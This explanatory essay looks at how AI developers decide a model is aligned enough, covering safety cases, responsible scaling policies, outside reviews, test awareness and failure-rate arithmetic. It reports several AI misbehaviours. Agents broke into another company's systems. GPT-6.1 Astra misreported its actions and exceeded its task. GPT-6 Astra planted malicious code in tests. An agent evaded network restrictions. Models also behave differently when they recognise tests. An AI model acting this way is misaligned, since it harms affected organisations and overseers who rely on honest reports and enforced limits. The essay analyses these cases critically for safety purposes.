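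The experiment supports Leike's expectation that AI can speed up the repair of known faults. It doesn't answer Gillen's argument, because researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults, and the agents have nothing to improve where no benchmark exists. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which they would need to do if developers kept building on the same model.

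### Whether the work ever ends

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that AI systems can change the target developers are aiming for, which we have so far assumed is fixed. People who live with AI may come to want different things because of it, which he calls "performative target shift". For example, they may gradually accept AI systems that act more independently.

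Suppose 60 percent of users approve of an assistant that makes purchases without asking, and 90 percent approve two years later. The assistant may have become better at guessing what users want, or users may have got used to not being asked. Developers can't tell which from approval ratings. If they wrote down the standard in advance and kept testing against the old standard alongside the new one, they could at least notice that it had changed, though people would still have to decide whether the reasons were good.

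Großmann also argues that aligned systems can add up to a harmful whole. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2026) in which teams of AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents, but their solutions were less ethical. He describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent recognised that this was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The agents in these cases may not have been well aligned to begin with, and Großmann concedes that none of the experiments he cites established that they were. The cases still give developers a reason to test groups of agents as well as single ones.

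His title overstates what he proves. The theorems he cites concern guarantees for every situation a complex system might meet. He accepts that developers can solve narrow, well-specified problems and that many uses don't require perfect behaviour, though rare failures add up when millions of people use a system. His argument therefore counts against the idea that alignment can be finished once and for all, but it is compatible with a minimum standard, provided people keep testing and revising that standard after a system is in use.

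The essay *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* makes a similar point by comparing alignment to marriage and parenthood, which people have to keep working at. One reader replied that a system people could rely on to do that work would be a solution. That seems right, but the system would have to stay reliable as it and the people around it changed.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to study when such reliability would last. They treat families of AI systems as competing populations. Developers and users copy some systems more than others, so behaviour that leads to more copies becomes more common, whether or not anyone intends this. In the model, an "aligned" system uses part of its resources to help humans, while a "self-directed" one uses all of them to copy itself.

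Self-directed systems would seem bound to win. But systems in the same family share software and equipment, so one failure can disable them all, and they may need humans to restore them. If humans prefer to restore the systems that helped them, helping works as a kind of insurance. When restoration is the only thing humans offer, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)a/r

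with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and use, and c is the share of its resources that a system gives up by helping. Humans restore an aligned system with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, and r is the difference between the two. Finally, a is the AI family's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of humans' ability to restore it. Suppose failures occur in 2 percent of cycles and helping costs 5 percent of a system's resources.

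| Accuracy of human restoration (s) | AI's ability to restore itself (a) | Aligned behaviour that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 90% | 0 | 28% |
| 90% | 0.20 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0% |

Alignment disappears in this example long before the systems can do without people. If people judge which systems are helpful with 90 percent accuracy, giving those judged helpful a bonus in normal times worth at least 6.25 percent of normal output would be enough for selection to favour full alignment. But everyone benefits when somebody does the work of telling helpful systems from self-directed ones, so people may leave that work to others. Lo and Zhao also find that selection can favour some helpful behaviour but too little for humans to survive.

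The model is highly simplified. It measures alignment by how much systems help people, regardless of their motives, and leaves out most of what developers do when they deliberately retrain a system. Still, it suggests that correction has to continue even after it seems to have worked. In the model, humans can establish alignment by restricting systems they judge to be self-directed, but the alignment gradually wears away if they lift the restrictions and no longer favour helpful systems in other ways. If human judgement is imperfect, very strong penalties may also favour systems that only appear to comply.

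## How do developers decide that a model is aligned enough?

If correction has to continue for as long as people use AI systems, a developer cannot wait for it to finish before releasing one, so someone has to decide whether the current model is aligned enough. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) considered this question for military AI, such as software that guides a weapon to its target. They conceded that complete assurance is arguably impossible and proposed that a system might pass if extensive testing found no violation of certain constraints, such as a ban on attacking inside a no-strike zone. Alignment is one of five gates in their proposal, so a system that fails it cannot compensate with accuracy or good training data.

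Commanders can at least list some things that a weapon must never do. A company whose model writes software, answers medical questions and runs errands for millions of people would need a much longer list, and would still miss things. The large developers therefore rely on written arguments, which draw on many tests but don't reduce the results to a score.

### Arguing that a model is safe enough

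Such an argument is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI companies did. This definition doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and neither does *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), in which "safe enough" means that a system poses no unacceptable risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea to training as well as release. A model that can reach the outside world during training can do harm before anyone releases it.

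Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. This applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets and that are capable of some subterfuge. In the near term, Anthropic is mostly concerned that models used inside AI companies might tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety.

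A model could meet this standard despite many faults, such as flattering its users or cheating on programming tests. To argue that a model meets it, a developer can show that the model is not capable of sabotage that nobody would notice, that restrictions and monitoring would stop such sabotage, or that the model has no tendency to deceive. Anthropic expects early arguments to rely mainly on what the model cannot do, and such arguments become weaker as models improve.

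Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims, including that the company's models probably lack strong covert abilities, that the faults it knows about are unlikely to do much harm, and that its list of possible threats is good enough. The boldest claim is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, its experience of adversarially designed training, how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. On each of these grounds alone, it rates such undetected misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so "very unlikely" depends on combining them.

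Combining the grounds for judging a model aligned enough, like combining several audits of one model, helps only if they would not all fail for the same reason. If Anthropic's models had learned to behave well whenever Anthropic examined them, both its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the new ones could mislead it.

If Anthropic were wrong about that claim, its other defences would be weaker too. Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe caused by an unnoticed fault of this kind. It also candidly lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly with scale. These are the problems most likely to make several parts of the argument fail at once.

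### What Claude should do if its values are wrong

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public document that describes the character the company wants the model to have, assumes that training is imperfect. The January 2026 version asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight, even over its own ethical judgement when the two conflict. Anthropic reasons that training may give a model mistaken values without anyone, including the model, noticing. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work or try to escape their control.

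The constitution also describes a wise and good agent, which is closer to an ideal. Anthropic wants Claude to respect oversight even if Claude falls short of that ideal, so respect for oversight works as a minimum standard. It is close to what Christiano meant by corrigibility. But writing down an aim doesn't show that training achieved it. Anthropic plans to assess models regularly once AI greatly speeds up AI research, including by studying their internal workings. The company also plans to have AI search Anthropic's development logs for training data or processes that don't fit the constitution.

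### Who makes the decision

At Anthropic, internal specialists draft each Risk Report, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

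*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares this arrangement with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI (2026) has since added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, some that it uses only internally.

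| Company | What it looks for | Who judges | What happens if there is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether its models could and would carry out catastrophic sabotage | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Stronger safeguards, or a delay that may depend on how far behind competitors are |
| OpenAI | Severe risks and, for GPT-6.1 Astra, whether the model kept to its authorised task and reported honestly | An internal advisory group, which reports to company leaders and a board committee | For GPT-6.1 Astra, no release and further training |
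| Google DeepMind | Whether a model has reached an alert threshold | Internal safety and compliance councils | The councils review and approve a response plan |

In each case the judges work for the company or sit on its board. They know more about the model than anybody else, but they also stand to lose if they refuse it. Anthropic must seek an outside review if the Trust asks for one, or if its Risk Report covers models that cross its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the company still makes the decision. A review that the Trust requests may stay private, while in the other case the reviewers publish their comments.

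In one such check in 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied private data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

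Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the company's progress could help others go faster and increase the danger. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public trusting METR's reading of evidence that nobody else outside the company can see. This is still better than relying only on the company that sells the model.

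### Some models released and one shelved

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Opus 5.5, and released both. So its release standard does not require each model to be at least as safe as the one before. An outsider can use the ratings to rank the two models by risk, but not to work out how close Anthropic came to refusing to release either one.

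OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 while reporting that the model had become harder to monitor. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

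The fault seems to have been linked to an improvement. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less prone to "laziness", meaning that it gave up less often when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to balance persistence against the danger of unauthorised action. If an agent repairing a website finds that it needs a password, the user would want it to ask. A lazy agent would stop instead, and an overly persistent one would look for the password in somebody else's files.

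Training can push a model the wrong way. Suppose the agent finishes 95 percent of such tasks if it takes passwords without permission but only 70 percent if it asks first, because users are often away from their desks. A developer who rewards finished tasks would be training it not to ask. To train it to ask, the developer would have to make the expected penalty for taking a password larger than a quarter of the reward for a finished task. If the developer catches one unauthorised action in ten, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed two and a half times that reward. An agent that misreports its actions is less likely to be caught, so the two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would have made each other harder to train away.

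Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the root cause but still use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, training them with rewards for the right behaviour. This resembles the plan to audit, rewind and retry, and carries the same risk that a model learns only to pass the tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI still finds it difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles.

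The company treats internal use as easier to reverse than release. In July 2026 it reported that it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks and later restored it. Stopping a model that only employees use affects fewer people than withdrawing one that customers have built into their businesses. But internal use can still cause harm if the model can reach outside systems, and a pause doesn't undo what the model has already done. In September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent that had got past its network restrictions during training. The alert came after 15 minutes, according to Mint, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours.

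### When a model recognises a test

In all these decisions, developers assume that a model's behaviour in tests is a reasonable guide to its behaviour in use. But a model may recognise a test from its artificial details and then behave better or worse than usual.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It gave the model cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment and counted how often, without being asked, the model carried out an attack by planting malicious code in software that others rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and zero for the still earlier GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set.

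In some runs the instructions ruled out anything not on a list, and GPT-6 Astra attacked anyway. Its reasoning sometimes described an action as outside the permitted scope, then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. AISI counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions, though it cautioned that OpenAI's usual safeguards were switched off and that the model's awareness of the simulation could have affected the results.

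Test awareness could have a large effect in either direction. Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of tests and actually misbehaves in 1 percent of similar situations.

| Behaviour when it recognises a test | Misbehaviour measured in tests | Misbehaviour when it thinks the situation is real |
|---|---|---|
| Never misbehaves | 0.2% | 1% |
| Behaves as usual | 1% | 1% |
| Treats the test as a game and misbehaves 36% of the time | 29% | 1% |

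So a result close to AISI's could come from a model that rarely attacks when it believes the targets are real, and a model with an excellent result could be five times worse than it looks. Nobody can calculate the true figure from the measured one without knowing how often the model recognises tests and how it behaves when it does.

The generous explanation, that a model attacks only what it believes is simulated, gives limited comfort because the model can be wrong. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems, mostly during security tests. Although the incidents don't establish how the models understood their situation, they show that a developer can't treat "it was only a test" as a safeguard.

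AISI's result also cannot by itself show whether OpenAI was right to release GPT-6 Astra. If one everyday task in 10,000 gave a model a similar opportunity to attack, a model handling 300,000 tasks a day would have 30 opportunities a day. If safeguards stopped 99 percent of attempts, a model that attacks in 29.2 percent of such cases would succeed about once every 11 days, and one that attacks in 6.3 percent about once every 53 days. If the safeguards stopped 99.99 percent, the more aggressive model would succeed about once every three years. Whether the release was right therefore depends as much on the model as on the safeguards, which a determined attacker may be able to get round.

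### Rare failures add up

Developers often report results as percentages, which can make a rare failure look negligible. A model that fails seriously in one task out of 100,000 avoids serious failure 99.999 percent of the time, but at 300,000 tasks a day it has three serious failures a day on average. These figures are hypothetical, like the others in the table.

| Serious failure rate | Tasks a day | Failures a day | Failures a year |
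|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,000 | 0.03 | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 | 1,100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 0.3 | 110 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1,200,000 | 6 | 2,200 |

The model in the last row fails half as often per task as the one in the second row but does four times as many tasks, so it produces twice as many failures. It still counts as more aligned by the measure that developers usually publish. To limit serious failures to about one a year at 300,000 tasks a day, a developer would need a failure rate of roughly one in 110 million tasks.

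Random tests before release will usually miss failures this rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure, which is as many tasks as the model would perform on its first day. Developers can find failures much faster by searching for them deliberately, but a deliberate search doesn't measure how often they occur.

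The 2026 incidents roughly indicate how many runs developers have to review to find serious misbehaviour. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic found its systems had hacked three organisations after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. If each break-in happened in a single run, that is about one run in 47,000. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, because security tests invite this sort of behaviour, but ordinary use is far more extensive.

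Monitoring can catch some failures before they do harm, but it misses others and raises false alarms. If a monitor caught 90 percent of the failures in the second row of the table, about 110 a year would still get through. If it also flagged one harmless task in a thousand, it would raise 300 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alert in a hundred would point to a real failure. The people reading the alerts might soon stop taking them seriously.

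A gradual release helps more than the low failure rate in the first row shows, because it gives the developer time to investigate each failure before the next few happen. At 3,000 tasks a day, reaching 300,000 tasks takes 100 days. This works only if the failures are recoverable. Investigating afterward might be too late if a single failure irreversibly raised the odds of a global catastrophe, as in Anthropic's bar.

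### Competition and delay

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this commitment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. It will still delay development if it has clear evidence of a lead, but only while it believes the lead is significant.

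Anthropic argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if the careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Whether a pause would raise or lower the total depends on how much it would increase the other developers' risk, which is hard to measure. Suppose a careful developer adds 1 unit of risk and a careless rival adds 4. If the careful one pauses and its customers and staff move to the rival, the total rises from 5 to 6 if the move increases the rival's risk by half, but falls to 4.4 if the increase is only a tenth.

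Every developer can make the same argument about the others, and each may honestly believe it is the careful one. Anthropic has tried to limit this by requiring its board and Trust to approve decisions that depend on such comparisons, and by promising to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company wouldn't follow in practice.

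WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident prompted the decision. He called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If capabilities are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, as METR estimates, a six-week delay now sets a company back as much as a twelve-week delay did then.

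According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Anthropic's shares rose nearly 16 percent on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what delay costs in the long run.

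Anthropic delayed a model it had not yet trained, whereas OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because of how it behaved. Waiting before training is in some ways easier, because there is no finished product to hold back and no test result to dispute. It also prevents harm during training, which a decision about release comes too late to prevent.

### Whether the bar is set before the results

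Critics suspect that AI companies choose their safety standards after seeing a model's test results, which would let them approve any model they liked. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough.

Anthropic's reasons come partly from trying the alternative. The first version of its policy, from 2023, called for tests with a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, the company reported that its methods could not give such predictions confidently, so in one area it had relied on observations and rough estimates. It had also replaced some of the policy's tests with ones it considered better. By February 2026, it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and it admitted that doing so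 took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that one of his original goals was to create "forcing functions", public standards that would push a company to work urgently on safety because missing them would be embarrassing. A forcing function doesn't require an ironclad commitment. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as exactly that kind of explicit commitment and had invited people to hold the company to it.

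In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke its promises, but argued that people had relied on those promises and that future cooperation between companies and governments would be harder as a result. In a second post, he called flexibility the new policy's basic design principle. A flexible policy can adapt to surprises, but it gives outsiders fewer ways to show that the company has broken it.

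Changing the rules can make them stricter. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and one of the changes gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review. A fixed rule can also be unclear. The threshold for automated research refers to AI doubling the rate of progress, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified that it meant the growth in capabilities.

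Even after this, people with similar evidence reached different conclusions. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, which includes the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

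A few days later, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on any model it had observed. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Declaring a threshold met before any single model clearly meets it is the cautious choice, and a company that was fitting the threshold to its products would be unlikely to make it. But the company also chose when to make the declaration, which came several months after the models that METR thought might have crossed the early-warning line.

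Developers can easily set some goals in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of being able, by January 2027, to find ways round its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October, after comparing its automated system's results with the outsiders'. Anthropic judged its own results, but it had specified the comparison and the deadline beforehand. The goal concerned misuse, where success is easier to recognise than it is for hidden motives.

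Developers are more likely to approve a flawed model if they can dismiss failed tests after seeing the results. Suppose a flawed model has a 70 percent chance of passing each of ten independent tests. It has a 3 percent chance of passing all ten, but a 65 percent chance of passing at least seven. If the developer can dismiss up to three failed tests as badly designed, most such models will pass.

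But some failed tests are badly designed. A sound model with a 95 percent chance of passing each test would still have a 40 percent chance of failing at least one of the ten, so a developer who could never discard a test would reject many good models. The developer could instead decide in advance who may discard a test, on what grounds, and what will happen if the model fails the rest. An outsider could then check whether the developer had followed this procedure, even while the tests were changing. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures, though that review does not cover whether its decisions were right.
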